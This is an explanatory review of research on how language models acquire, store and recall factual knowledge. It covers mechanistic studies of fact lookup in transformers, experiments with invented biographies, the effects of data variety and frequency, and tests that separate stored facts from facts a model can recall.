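# How training data and stored knowledge become connected to what language models do

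## From training text to behaviour: the steps in between

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by running a very large collection of documents, the training corpus, through a neural network and adjusting the network until it predicts those documents well. The finished model retains information from the documents only in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge, as opposed to information in context, which is in the text the model is reading when it answers.

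Several steps lie between a sentence in the training corpus and the model's later behaviour, and a fact can be lost at any of them. A model may have been trained on a fact, and may even be able to recite it, but still complete a task without using it.

### How training works

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document the network takes the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This is next-token prediction. Training then compares the prediction with the token that really follows, and the size of the error is the loss:

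loss = −log p(actual next token | tokens before it)

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Anya Briar Forger worked at Meta Platforms". Anya is invented, which experimenters like because a model can have learned about her only from the text it was given. If the network gives "Meta" a probability of 0.001 after "worked at", the loss on that word is about 6.9, whereas at a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. The gradient gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next batch of text.

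Pretraining is the long first stage of training and, for large models, uses a corpus of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions with good answers, so that the model responds to requests. After that, people use the model by giving it a prompt, which is text for it to continue or answer. An ordinary prompt does not change the model's weights.

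Pretraining optimises a network only to predict its training text, so any ability to use a fact later is a by-product. For the sentence about Anya, the loss falls as the network makes "Meta" more likely after those particular words. The loss does not measure whether the model could answer "Where did Anya work?" or recognise that Anya should not judge a complaint against Meta. If those abilities appear, it is because the weight changes that helped with the sentence happen to help elsewhere too, or because predicting other documents required something similar. This happens often, which is why language models are useful at all.

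Fine-tuning on questions trains a model to give usable answers, but directly only for the questions in the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning can also damage stored knowledge. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies and found that fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted what the models had stored about the earlier ones.

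### Five questions about one fact

"Does the model know where Anya worked?" contains five separate questions. Was the fact in the training data? Do the weights encode it? Can the model recall it? Does the model use it when a task needs it? Can the model combine it with other facts?

Testing the first means searching the corpus, which is hard because a document may call Anya "she" or "the engineer", and the results may include a different Anya. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, annotated English Wikipedia so that each mention of a person, place or organisation points to a unique identifier, including mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They then trained models of up to a billion parameters on that text and recorded which training step introduced which passage. As they retrieved more passages per entity, over 97% of those found by identifier were still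 correct, while the precision of string search fell as low as 27%. Their models also show that a fact's presence in the data does not guarantee that a model will learn it. On a set of questions about facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, the models scored 7.4% overall, against 66% where the two entities in the question often appeared together in the corpus.

Those low scores do not show whether the model never stored the missing facts or stored them but failed to recall them. To separate the two cases, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests for encoding by recreating the conditions of training. The model gets the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and has to fill in the rest. For Anya, that would be her biography up to "worked at". A second version adds a direct question after the same lead-in. A fact counts as encoded if more than half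 of the gradable answers to either version are right. Passing is good evidence that a fact is stored, provided the answer is hard to guess, but failing is weaker evidence that it isn't, since a stored fact might not surface under these two prompts.

An encoded fact may be little more than a memorised sentence, so Calderon and colleagues test recall without the passage, using plain questions such as "Where did Anya Briar Forger work?" They ask about each fact four times, in two wordings and in both directions. Their example of a failure is a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Among 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, frontier models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98%, yet failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without thinking (without first writing out text for themselves).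 The Oasis case is a real failure on any definition, but some of the gap comes from the definitions used, because a fact counts as encoded after one success and as recalled only if the model does well on all four questions.

If the model can recall Anya's old job when asked, the next test is a task that needs this fact but doesn't ask for it. The tester tells the model that a complaint against Meta requires an impartial referee and lists Anya among the candidates. The tester then runs the task again with a sentence about her old job in the prompt. If the model rules her out only on the second run, it can evidently reason about conflicts of interest, but it did not apply that reasoning to what it could recall about her job on the first run.

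Even a change in the form of the question can be enough to lose a fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages of the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, in six formats such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store, a fact retrievable in any of them should also be retrievable in every other format the model had already mastered. Write E(f, t) for the first stage at which the model retrieves fact f in format t. The prediction is then

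E(f, t) ≤ max( earliest stage at which f appears in any other format, stage at which the model masters t )

It failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 checkable pairs of fact and format, and in 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Facts that first appeared in formats where the model must produce the answer generally carried over to the other formats. The reverse did not hold, so recognition (picking the right answer from a list) is a poor guide to recall. Some of the late facts may have arrived at a later stage. All six formats also name the subject and ask about it directly, whereas the referee task gives the model less help than any of them.

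The last test is a two-hop question: "In which city does the company that Anya Briar Forger worked for have its headquarters?" The experimenter first checks that the model can separately recall that Anya worked for Meta and where Meta has its headquarters. A model could pass the referee test and fail this one, because the referee prompt names both Anya and Meta and the model only has to connect them. The headquarters question doesn't name Meta, the bridge entity that links Anya to the city, so the model has to supply it on the way to the answer.

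A model can also pass a later test after failing an earlier one. Calderon and colleagues have a separate category for facts that fail the encoding test but that the model gets right with thinking. They attribute these correct answers to inference from other facts, educated guessing, or storage that their test missed. For example, someone who had never heard of Anya might guess a large technology company from her degree.

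### How a transformer looks up a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the prompt and revises it layer by layer. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a feed-forward network (an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) adds the result of processing each token by itself. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the MLP acts as a table of memories, in which the first matrix holds keys that each respond to some pattern in the text so far, and the second holds values that, in the upper layers, tend to favour the tokens likely to follow. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where single facts enter the computation. They gave the model GPT-2 XL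 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the subject's name so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Among the states early in the prompt, the decisive ones were in the middle layers at the last token of the name, and most of their effect came through the MLPs.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) divided this into three steps, based on experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-J. In the prompt "Anya Briar Forger worked at", the early layers' MLPs first add much of what the weights store about Anya, such as her birthplace, university and employer, to the vector for "Forger". Information about the relation, "worked at", then passes to the last position in the prompt. Finally, attention at that position in the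 upper layers uses the relation to extract the employer from the vector for "Forger". The evidence for the first step is that cancelling the early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words readable from the subject's vector by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. For the last step, in 68% of GPT-2's correct answers, the top candidate in some attention layer's output at the last position was the answer.

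Research since this outline was proposed has complicated most of it, though *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, still treats it as the canonical picture. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports that extraction is less selective than the outline suggests. In the model Pythia-2.8b, some attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) extract an attribute of the subject regardless of the question, so "Michael Jordan is from the country of" still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads raise the scores of many countries regardless of the subject. The right answer gets the highest total score because the heads' contributions add up, even when no single one would have been enough.

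There is less support for the idea that each fact is stored in one particular place. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where Meng's tracing method located 652 facts in GPT-J with where an edit to the weights could overwrite them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result explained a further 0.1 percentage points. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer a possible reason in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, a study of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they replaced her name's vectors in some layers with those from a prompt about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". For most facts, the name had to pass through several layers, often with gaps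 between them, and a different, deeper set of layers could usually serve the same function. They suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a necessary stage in the processing, which need not be where the fact is stored.

The roles of MLPs and attention layers may also differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the importance of early MLPs in GPT and Llama models but found that early attention layers contributed more in Qwen-based models. That result is tentative because their main comparison uses small models and 100 prompts for each, and one of their three interventions barely showed the effect, which they attribute to the intervention itself. When the right answer depends on a date, as with Anya's employer in 2019, the date can act by changing the subject's vector or by reaching the final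 position directly. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that most queries in four open models used both routes.

The most important finding on the fourth of the five questions, whether a model uses what it can recall, again comes from Elhelo and colleagues. They searched for small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that a model needs to produce one fact in one question format. For facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing such a set cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The search favours components that separate cleanly, so it could overlook shared ones. Even so, the result fits badly with the idea that a model looks up facts in a single table for every task.

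Most of these experiments begin with prompts that the model already answers correctly. They describe successful recall, and give only indirect evidence about why a model fails to produce a fact it has stored or why a task never triggers recall.

### Forwards from the data, backwards from an output

Researchers study the link between data and behaviour in two directions. Working forwards, they control or record what a model reads and then test what it can do. Gottesman and colleagues found that models learn facts better when the text names entities outright than when it refers to them indirectly. Zucchet and colleagues trained models on invented biographies and tracked how the mechanism for looking up facts developed. The models first learned which attribute values were common, then stalled while attention to the person's name developed, and only then learned which values belonged to which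 person. Such control usually requires small models and often artificial text.

Training data attribution works backwards from something a model has produced to the training examples responsible for it. If a model answers "Meta Platforms" when asked about Anya, an index like the one Gottesman and colleagues built can list the documents that mention her, but some of them may have contributed nothing to the answer. The answer may also owe a good deal to documents that never mention her, such as the thousands of biographies from which the model learned that a company's name tends to follow "worked at".

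## Seeing a fact in training versus being able to recall it

Whether a model can recall where Anya worked depends on whether her biography is in the corpus, how the corpus words and orders her facts, and what else the model reads. Researchers have difficulty separating these influences when a model is trained on web text. A model that names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography or from that very question and its answer. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) avoids this problem by using only invented people, and much of the later work on recall builds on its experiment.

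### The biography experiment

Their data describe 100,000 people, including Anya, with six attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city where the employer has its headquarters. A program picked the first five independently and at random, so Anya's university and major don't help predict her employer. Her employer determines the headquarters city. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing from about 50 templates for each sentence. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the attributes always appear in the order listed above, and the person's name appears only in the first sentence.

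Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on all the biographies, going through the set 540 times. They fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and then asked the same kinds of question about the other half. The model's training had included these people's biographies but no questions about them. Fine-tuning had covered questions about 50,000 other people, so a wrong answer was unlikely to result from misinterpreting the question.

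The pretrained model reproduced the biographies almost perfectly, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each attribute, so it had encoded the facts. After full fine-tuning, it answered questions about the half of the people in the fine-tuning set almost perfectly, but got only 9.7% right for the other half. Even 9.7% overstates its recall, because 33% accuracy on birth dates raised the average, and a model that always answered "New York" would get 13.7% of the headquarters cities right.

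A model with 682 million parameters that read each biography 1,350 times also failed. Accuracy rose only slightly when Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction on top of them, so the failure was not simply due to fine-tuning overwriting what pretraining had stored.

It did help to restate the same facts in training with different wording, order or language, which is called knowledge augmentation. The table gives accuracy for the half of the people whose questions the model had never seen.

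| What the model read in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One biography per person, order differs between people | 4.4% |
| Five reworded biographies per person, fixed order | 41% |
| The same six sentences per person in five different orders | 70% |
| Five reworded biographies per person, each shuffled | 96.6% |
| One fixed biography per person, with questions about half the people mixed in | 86.6% |

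French translations of the biographies also raised accuracy, to about 40%. In the second row, where accuracy was 4.4%, sentence order varies widely across the corpus, but each person still has only one text. Variety helped when the same person's facts appeared in different versions.

### What the employer becomes attached to

Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to find out how the pretrained model had stored the facts. They ran biographies through the model, stopped just before each attribute, and trained the probes to predict the coming attributes from the model's internal state at that point. The probing setup also included a small adjustment to the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), but the rest of the model stayed frozen. If a probe succeeds, the attribute is linearly readable at that point in the text.

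In the single fixed version, Anya's biography gives her name and birth date, then her birth city, Princeton. Just before the city, the probe's average accuracy across people in predicting the employer is 1.2%, compared with about 1.5% for always guessing the most common employer. The average is 1.3% after the city and 2.4% after her university, MIT. It jumps to 99.5% after her major, Communications, and the words "She had a professional role at".

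So the model could supply the employer only when the rest of the biography came first. In effect, it had learned that someone born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 who studied Communications at MIT works for Meta. A question about Anya contains none of those details. This also explains why birth dates did better than the other attributes, since only the birth date always came directly after the name.

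The loss is no lower when the model links a person's employer to their name rather than to their birth date and city. The data allow 67,200 birth dates and 200 birth cities, or over 13 million combinations, so among 100,000 people the date and city together identify almost everyone. By the time the text reaches the employer, the model can predict it just as well from those details as from the name.

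Shuffling removes this shortcut. If one of Anya's biographies puts the employer straight after her name, the model can predict the employer only from the name. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes read all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy before the text had stated any of them. Even replacing "she" with the full name in the fixed biographies raised the employer probe's accuracy just before the birth city from 1.2% to 53%. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model only a person's name, the probes' accuracy closely tracked how well the fine-tuned model answered questions.

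Geva and colleagues described recall as a process in which the model adds a person's attributes to the vector for their name, and a later layer extracts one of them. The biography experiment shows that this process develops when the training data make the name useful for predicting what comes next, and that memorising the text does not guarantee it.

Allen-Zhu and Li found the same problem in a BERT-type model, which learns by filling in hidden words and, unlike models that read from left to right, can see the text on both sides of each gap. The model tended to link words to those most closely associated with them, such as the city "Bellevue" to the state "WA", and again failed to recall most attributes that consist of several related words.

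### Help from other people's biographies

Anya's employer may not come first in any of the five random orders. It never would for about 40% of people, yet the probes can read the employer from the name for nearly everyone. The model must therefore apply some of what it learns about storing one person's facts to storing another's.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this carry-over by adding 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, while leaving the original people with one biography each. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies were unchanged and the model had seen no questions about them. Probes could also recover more of the original people's attributes from their names.

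The extra text has to resemble the text that states the facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with general Wikipedia articles and books, the model's English improved but its recall of the other biographies remained poor. A model may therefore easily recall a person who appears in only one document if the corpus describes enough other people in similar documents and in varied ways.

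### Mixing questions into training

The 86.6% in the table came from a model that read one fixed biography per person but saw questions about half the people during pretraining instead of afterwards. Allen-Zhu and Li call this mixed training. The model first picked up facts about half the people from the questions, then memorised those people's biographies, and only later learned to answer questions about the others. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers before the textbook. Questions made up 80% of the training entries, far more than in ordinary pretraining, and a higher share of questions gave better results.

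Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, examined why mixing works in models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, Pythia and Qwen 3 models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on fixed-order biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them. They trained one version of each model on the biographies and then the questions, and another on both mixed together in random order. Both versions memorised the biographies and questions they trained on, but the mixed version scored over 38 percentage points higher on questions about the remaining people.

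Zhang and colleagues then compared the model's internal state when it was about to produce an attribute in a biography with its state when it was about to answer a question about the same attribute. Recall succeeded mostly when the two states were similar enough. For people's jobs in the Llama model, 76% of cases passed this threshold after mixed training and 20% after training in two stages. To measure how much the difference cost, they trained a linear readout on question states, applied it to both kinds of state, and computed

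failure ratio = (accuracy from biography state − accuracy from question state) / accuracy from biography state

If the readout finds the right job for 80 of 100 people from their biographies but only 20 from the questions, the ratio is 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the facts available in the biography state are missing from the question state. The ratio was high after two-stage training and low after mixed training.

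They trace the difference to the gradients. If a model trains on biographies and questions together, a weight change that makes Anya's biography more predictable also tends to improve the answer to a question about her. For facts that the mixed models recalled, the gradients from the two formats had a similarity of about 0.8 to 1 throughout training. In two-stage training, the similarity stayed below 0.7 even after the questions were introduced. Mixed training also made the model less dependent on the surrounding biography. A probe given only the person's name and a phrase such as "was involved in work as" reached 81.6% of the accuracy it had with the full preceding text, compared with 47.8% after two-stage training. This agrees with the probe results of Allen-Zhu and Li. The causal claim is a little less secure, because the main analysis compares the states that training produced and does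 not test whether aligning the gradients restores recall.

### What theory proves for a one-layer model

Fine-tuning works well on most large models even though questions don't make up four fifths of their pretraining data, so we need to explain when it can make a model able to recall facts that the fine-tuning data doesn't include. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) derive a condition for this in a much simplified transformer with one attention layer and one MLP. Each training sentence consists of irrelevant context, a subject, a relation phrase such as "hails from", and an answer. Frequent facts appear with K different phrases from a pool R of phrases with the same meaning, and rare facts appear with only one. A question contains just the subject and a token that marks the question format.

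Under certain regularity conditions, they prove that pretraining brings the model close to the lowest possible loss. Attention learns to suppress the irrelevant context, and the MLP stores features that connect subjects, phrases and answers. Fine-tuning then turns the question format into a trigger for the phrases under which the model stored the fine-tuning facts. Any other fact stored under those phrases becomes answerable too. If N is the number of facts in the fine-tuning set, stored facts can remain out of reach when

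N × K is no more than about the size of R

while the error becomes exponentially small once the questions cover enough phrases.

Suppose the pool holds 50 phrases and the fine-tuning set has 20 facts. If pretraining gave each fact one random phrase, the fine-tuning questions would cover about 17 of the 50 phrases, so a fact stored only under "hails from" would probably stay inaccessible. With five phrases per fact, the questions would cover about 44. Xu and Chen report that experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 on questions about real entities follow the predicted trends.

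This result explains how well-covered facts can help poorly covered ones, as the celebrities did, but it does not explain the 9.7%. In that experiment the fine-tuning set covered 50,000 people and each attribute had only about 50 templates, so coverage should have been ample. The simplified model cannot reproduce that failure because its sentences contain one fact each and it has no information about word order, so it could never learn to predict Anya's employer from her university. The theorem describes a separate way to lose access to a fact, in which the model ties the fact to a phrase that fine-tuning did not cover.

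### How recall develops during training

Recall also takes time to develop. Zucchet and colleagues tested their models on facts about each person in wordings that had not yet appeared in training for that person, so that a memorised sentence would not count as knowledge. The models went through a plateau before they learned anything about particular people, and its length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. During this plateau, the loss on each attribute matched that of an ideal model that uses how common each value is but has no information about individuals. With 263 equally common employers, that loss would be log 263, or about 5.6.

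An experiment showed that the models were still learning during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues saved a model at various points in training, then trained a new one from scratch using the saved model's attention patterns in place of its own. When the patterns came from the end of the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Their explanation is that a model can only store Anya's employer efficiently once attention links the position where it predicts "Meta" to her name; until then, training spreads the corrections for errors on "Meta" over many irrelevant words.

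This gives a partial explanation of why celebrities help. If a few people appear very often, the model can develop the right attention patterns on them and then use the same patterns for everyone else. Zucchet and colleagues varied this by making the i-th most common person appear with a frequency proportional to

1 / i^α

where α = 0 makes everyone equally frequent. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. However, an uneven mix slows down the next phase, because the model then sees the least common people too seldom to learn about them. The best results came from a change of data partway through, with a small group of people at the start and the whole population afterwards.

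As soon as the models began to learn where people in the training data worked, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the data, though with less confidence than for people who were. Zucchet and colleagues think this overconfidence partly explains why fine-tuning on new people damaged stored facts. Attention patterns barely changed as this happened, so they attribute the damage to the associations in the MLP layers. Including some of the old biographies in the fine-tuning data reduced the loss of stored facts but did not prevent the initial drop.

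### How much variety is enough

*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) tests whether more rewording is always better, in a setting small enough to try many combinations. Each of the 100 facts is a pair of tokens, which a program inserts into random background sequences drawn from ten templates. The templates differ in their background statistics, in the positions of the two fact tokens, or in both. At a diversity of 0.2, each fact appears in two of the ten templates during training, and a four-layer transformer is tested on completing it in the other eight. Each fact appears about equally often at every level of diversity, so the comparison separates the effect of variety from that of repetition.

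The models eventually learned all the facts in the templates they had trained on, but they learned more slowly when diversity was high. In new templates, the effect of diversity depended on how long the models had trained. After about 3,000 steps, intermediate diversity gave the best recall. After 16,000 steps, the high-diversity models had caught up, but models at the lowest levels still failed in two of the three set-ups, and further training did not help. In the third set-up, the fact tokens always occupied the same positions, which was a strong enough cue that low diversity only delayed recall.

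Behnia and colleagues also tested whether diverse data could repair a model trained on low-diversity data. They froze everything except the final layer, which turns internal states into tokens, and retrained that layer on diverse data. Recall hardly improved. But a new final layer trained on the internal states of a high-diversity model could learn the facts even from low-diversity data. These results fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that fine-tuning often comes too late, and support their advice to rewrite rare but important material before pretraining.

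### Counting how often a fact appears

Researchers usually cannot control the wording of real corpora, so they count relevant documents or passages instead. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) estimated how often a model had seen a fact in training from the number of documents about it. Many later studies count the passages that contain both the subject and the answer. In the Wikipedia-trained models of Gottesman and colleagues, this count predicted accuracy better than counts of either entity alone or the number of page views. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 such passages but hardly any better on rarer ones.

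The pattern holds well beyond English Wikipedia. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a strong link between fact frequency and recall across languages in OLMo models. The link appears early in pretraining and then becomes more pronounced. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and fitted a curve of roughly this form:

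recall = σ(a · log(model size) + b · log(topic frequency) + c)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Across 16 models from four families, model size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation in recall, and 74–94% within single families. The frequency measure covers whole topics, so it does little to explain why a model recalls one reference and not another on the same topic.

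Individual facts often depart from the trend. Between checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart, Gottesman and colleagues' billion-parameter model learned 8% of the rarest facts (one to ten co-occurrences) and forgot 5.2% of those with over a thousand. Recall also seems to depend on when a fact occurred in training and whether the text named its entities explicitly. Explicit naming made the largest difference for the most frequent facts. Its benefit is consistent with the effect of replacing "she" with the full name in the invented biographies.

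A correlation between co-occurrence counts and recall does not establish that co-occurrence causes recall. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), which relates term frequencies to how models represent facts internally, makes no causal claim because testing one would require pretraining again on altered data. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, run such a test on a smaller scale. They choose facts that a model had learned by a given checkpoint, find the documents from just before that checkpoint that mention both subject and answer, alter them, and retrain from the previous checkpoint. To test whether co-occurrence taught the model that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they would alter the documents so that none in that stretch of training mentions both Paris and France. Their results show that co-occurrence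 is not the only cause of factual recall, and that current ways of finding the relevant documents do not fully account for what models can do.

A document can convey a fact without putting its subject and answer in the same sentence. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model trained on Persian text without any sentence containing both still got many of the facts right in Persian. Removing text that mentioned the subject, whether or not it mentioned the answer, lowered recall more, but it also took out 8.5% of the Persian tokens. The researchers attribute the drop to the missing facts because they also removed a similar amount of text at random as a control. Some of the remaining correct answers could have come from English, since the study measured transfer between languages.

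Mention counts also don't separate repetition from variety of wording. A fact mentioned a thousand times on the web has usually appeared in hundreds of wordings, so a high count may predict recall partly because it reflects that variety. In the biography experiment, which separates the two, the 682-million-parameter model trained on each biography 1,350 times without varied wording and still could not answer the questions.

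### Are invented biographies too artificial?

The templated biographies differ from ordinary text because they always give the same six facts in the same order, and the model sees each one word for word hundreds of times. To test whether the templates caused the failure, Allen-Zhu and Li had a Llama model write freer biographies of the same people. In the Llama version, Anya is a social media strategist who loves travelling, and her employer comes before her birth date. With one such biography per person, models again memorised the text and failed on the questions. Adding celebrities with five Llama-written biographies each raised accuracy on the others from 10.0% to 76.3%, and mixed training gave 77.7%. More natural wording therefore did not remove the effect, although these texts still cover the same six facts and the model still read each of them about a thousand times.

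Small scale and a lack of prior training do not seem to explain the failure either. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results in follow-up work with a billion parameters and 20 million people, and the models of Zhang and colleagues had already gone through ordinary pretraining. However, all of these tests use clean, invented facts that contradict nothing the model has read before.

The stronger part of the objection is about how often the failure occurs in practice. Web text is much more like the conditions that worked than the one that produced 9.7%, because it repeats well-known facts in many forms, contains many questions with answers, and describes millions of people in varied ways. Real people's attributes are also related to each other, so a model can sometimes guess what it cannot recall. The 9.7% is therefore weak evidence of how many facts a commercial model has stored but cannot produce.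 The experiment is more realistic for something like a company's internal records, where each item may appear once, in a fixed format that little else in the training data resembles.

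## Stored facts that cannot be recalled

In the biography experiment, the researchers knew that a model had stored Anya's employer even when it failed to recall it, because they had written the training data themselves. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights or training data of most commercial models, so they can judge a wrong answer only from the model's behaviour. Calderon and colleagues at Google Research designed their tests of encoding and recall for this situation, as part of a method they call knowledge profiling.

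### Knowledge profiling

In an August 2026 post, Calderon and colleagues explain that they use the terms encoding, recall and recognition by analogy with human memory. To measure all three, they built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each fact.

One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test encoding by giving the passage up to the bassist's name. Four test recall. Two of these are direct questions, which ask for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text (the bassist), and two are reverse questions, which ask for the band. The last four test recognition by repeating the recall questions with four options each.

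Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions, then used Google Search to discard those with more than one possible answer. Calderon and colleagues ran 13 models with and without thinking and collected eight answers to each question, about 4.5 million in all. In their terms, a model knows a fact if more than half of its gradable answers are right on each of the four recall questions. The encoding test always runs without thinking, while the test of knowledge runs both ways, which gives five profiles:

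| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Direct recall | yes | yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

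Thinking reduced the share of facts that were encoded but could not be recalled, from 26% to 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 12% for GPT-5. Even with thinking, failed recall causes far more of these two models' errors than missing facts do.

The strict definition of knowledge explains only part of the gap. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it failed on about 17% even without the requirement to answer in reverse. Calderon and colleagues also compared questions that stay close to the Wikipedia text with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests, and found no significant effect of wording after correcting for the number of tests.

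They also conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures rose from 13% of facts at one billion parameters to 32% at 27 billion. But recall failures include only facts that a model has encoded, and the 27-billion-parameter model encoded over five times as many as the one-billion-parameter model. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fell from about 91% to 41%. Size therefore improved both storage and recall, although recall was the larger source of error in the biggest model.

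### Rare facts

Kandpal and colleagues, among others, had found that models do badly on facts that few documents mention, and many researchers took this to mean that the models had not stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. When answering without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, so the gap in recall was about four times as large as the gap in encoding. Ten of the 13 models showed the same pattern. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which often had not encoded the rare facts.

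This fits the previous section's findings on variety. A fact on an obscure page probably appears in few other wordings or settings, so a model may learn it mainly as part of one passage. However, page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data. Even facts on unpopular Wikipedia pages are relatively easy for models to encode, because developers often include Wikipedia in their corpora. The best models' encoding rates of 95–98% are therefore weak evidence of how well models encode facts that appear only in a local newspaper or an old forum post.

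### Does completing the passage prove storage?

The passages in the encoding test are about 100 words long and might contain enough information for a model to work out an answer it has never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini reject any fact with a guessable answer and by switching off thinking. These precautions don't show how often guessing still succeeds. One could measure that by giving a model passages about events after its training ended, since any correct completions would have to be guesses.

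A model probably couldn't guess the name of Love and Money's bassist. But if a passage describes an Italian film and gives its year, there may be only a few festivals where the film could have premiered. Gemma 3 1B read the same passages and failed to complete 85% of the facts, so the passages don't reveal most of the answers. However, a larger model is better at guessing, so it could have guessed some of the answers that Gemma 3 1B missed.

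For 21.5% of the facts, GPT-5 failed the recall questions without thinking but answered all four with thinking. It did not have the passage when it answered, so guessing from the passage cannot explain these results. Such guessing could explain part of the 12.2% of facts that GPT-5 completed in the passage but never recalled, so some of these may belong under encoding failure.

Even when a fact legitimately passes the encoding test, it is also unclear what it means to say that the model has stored it. The model had attached Anya's employer to her other details instead of her name. That fact would pass the test and count as a recall failure, yet fine-tuning did not make it recallable. Calderon and colleagues suggest that developers address recall failures after pretraining. That may work for facts that a model has linked too weakly to their subject, but it is less promising for facts that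 it has hardly linked to their subject at all.

### Right answers in the model's internal states

Another way to look for unexpressed knowledge avoids passages and examines the model's internal states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question, they pair every right answer in a pool with every wrong one and compute

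K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

If the pool for a question about an author contains one right name and four wrong ones, K is 0.75 when the right name outscores three of the wrong ones. K depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, such as the probability of producing an answer, or of continuing with "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe, which uses the model's hidden state for a question and a candidate answer to predict whether the answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

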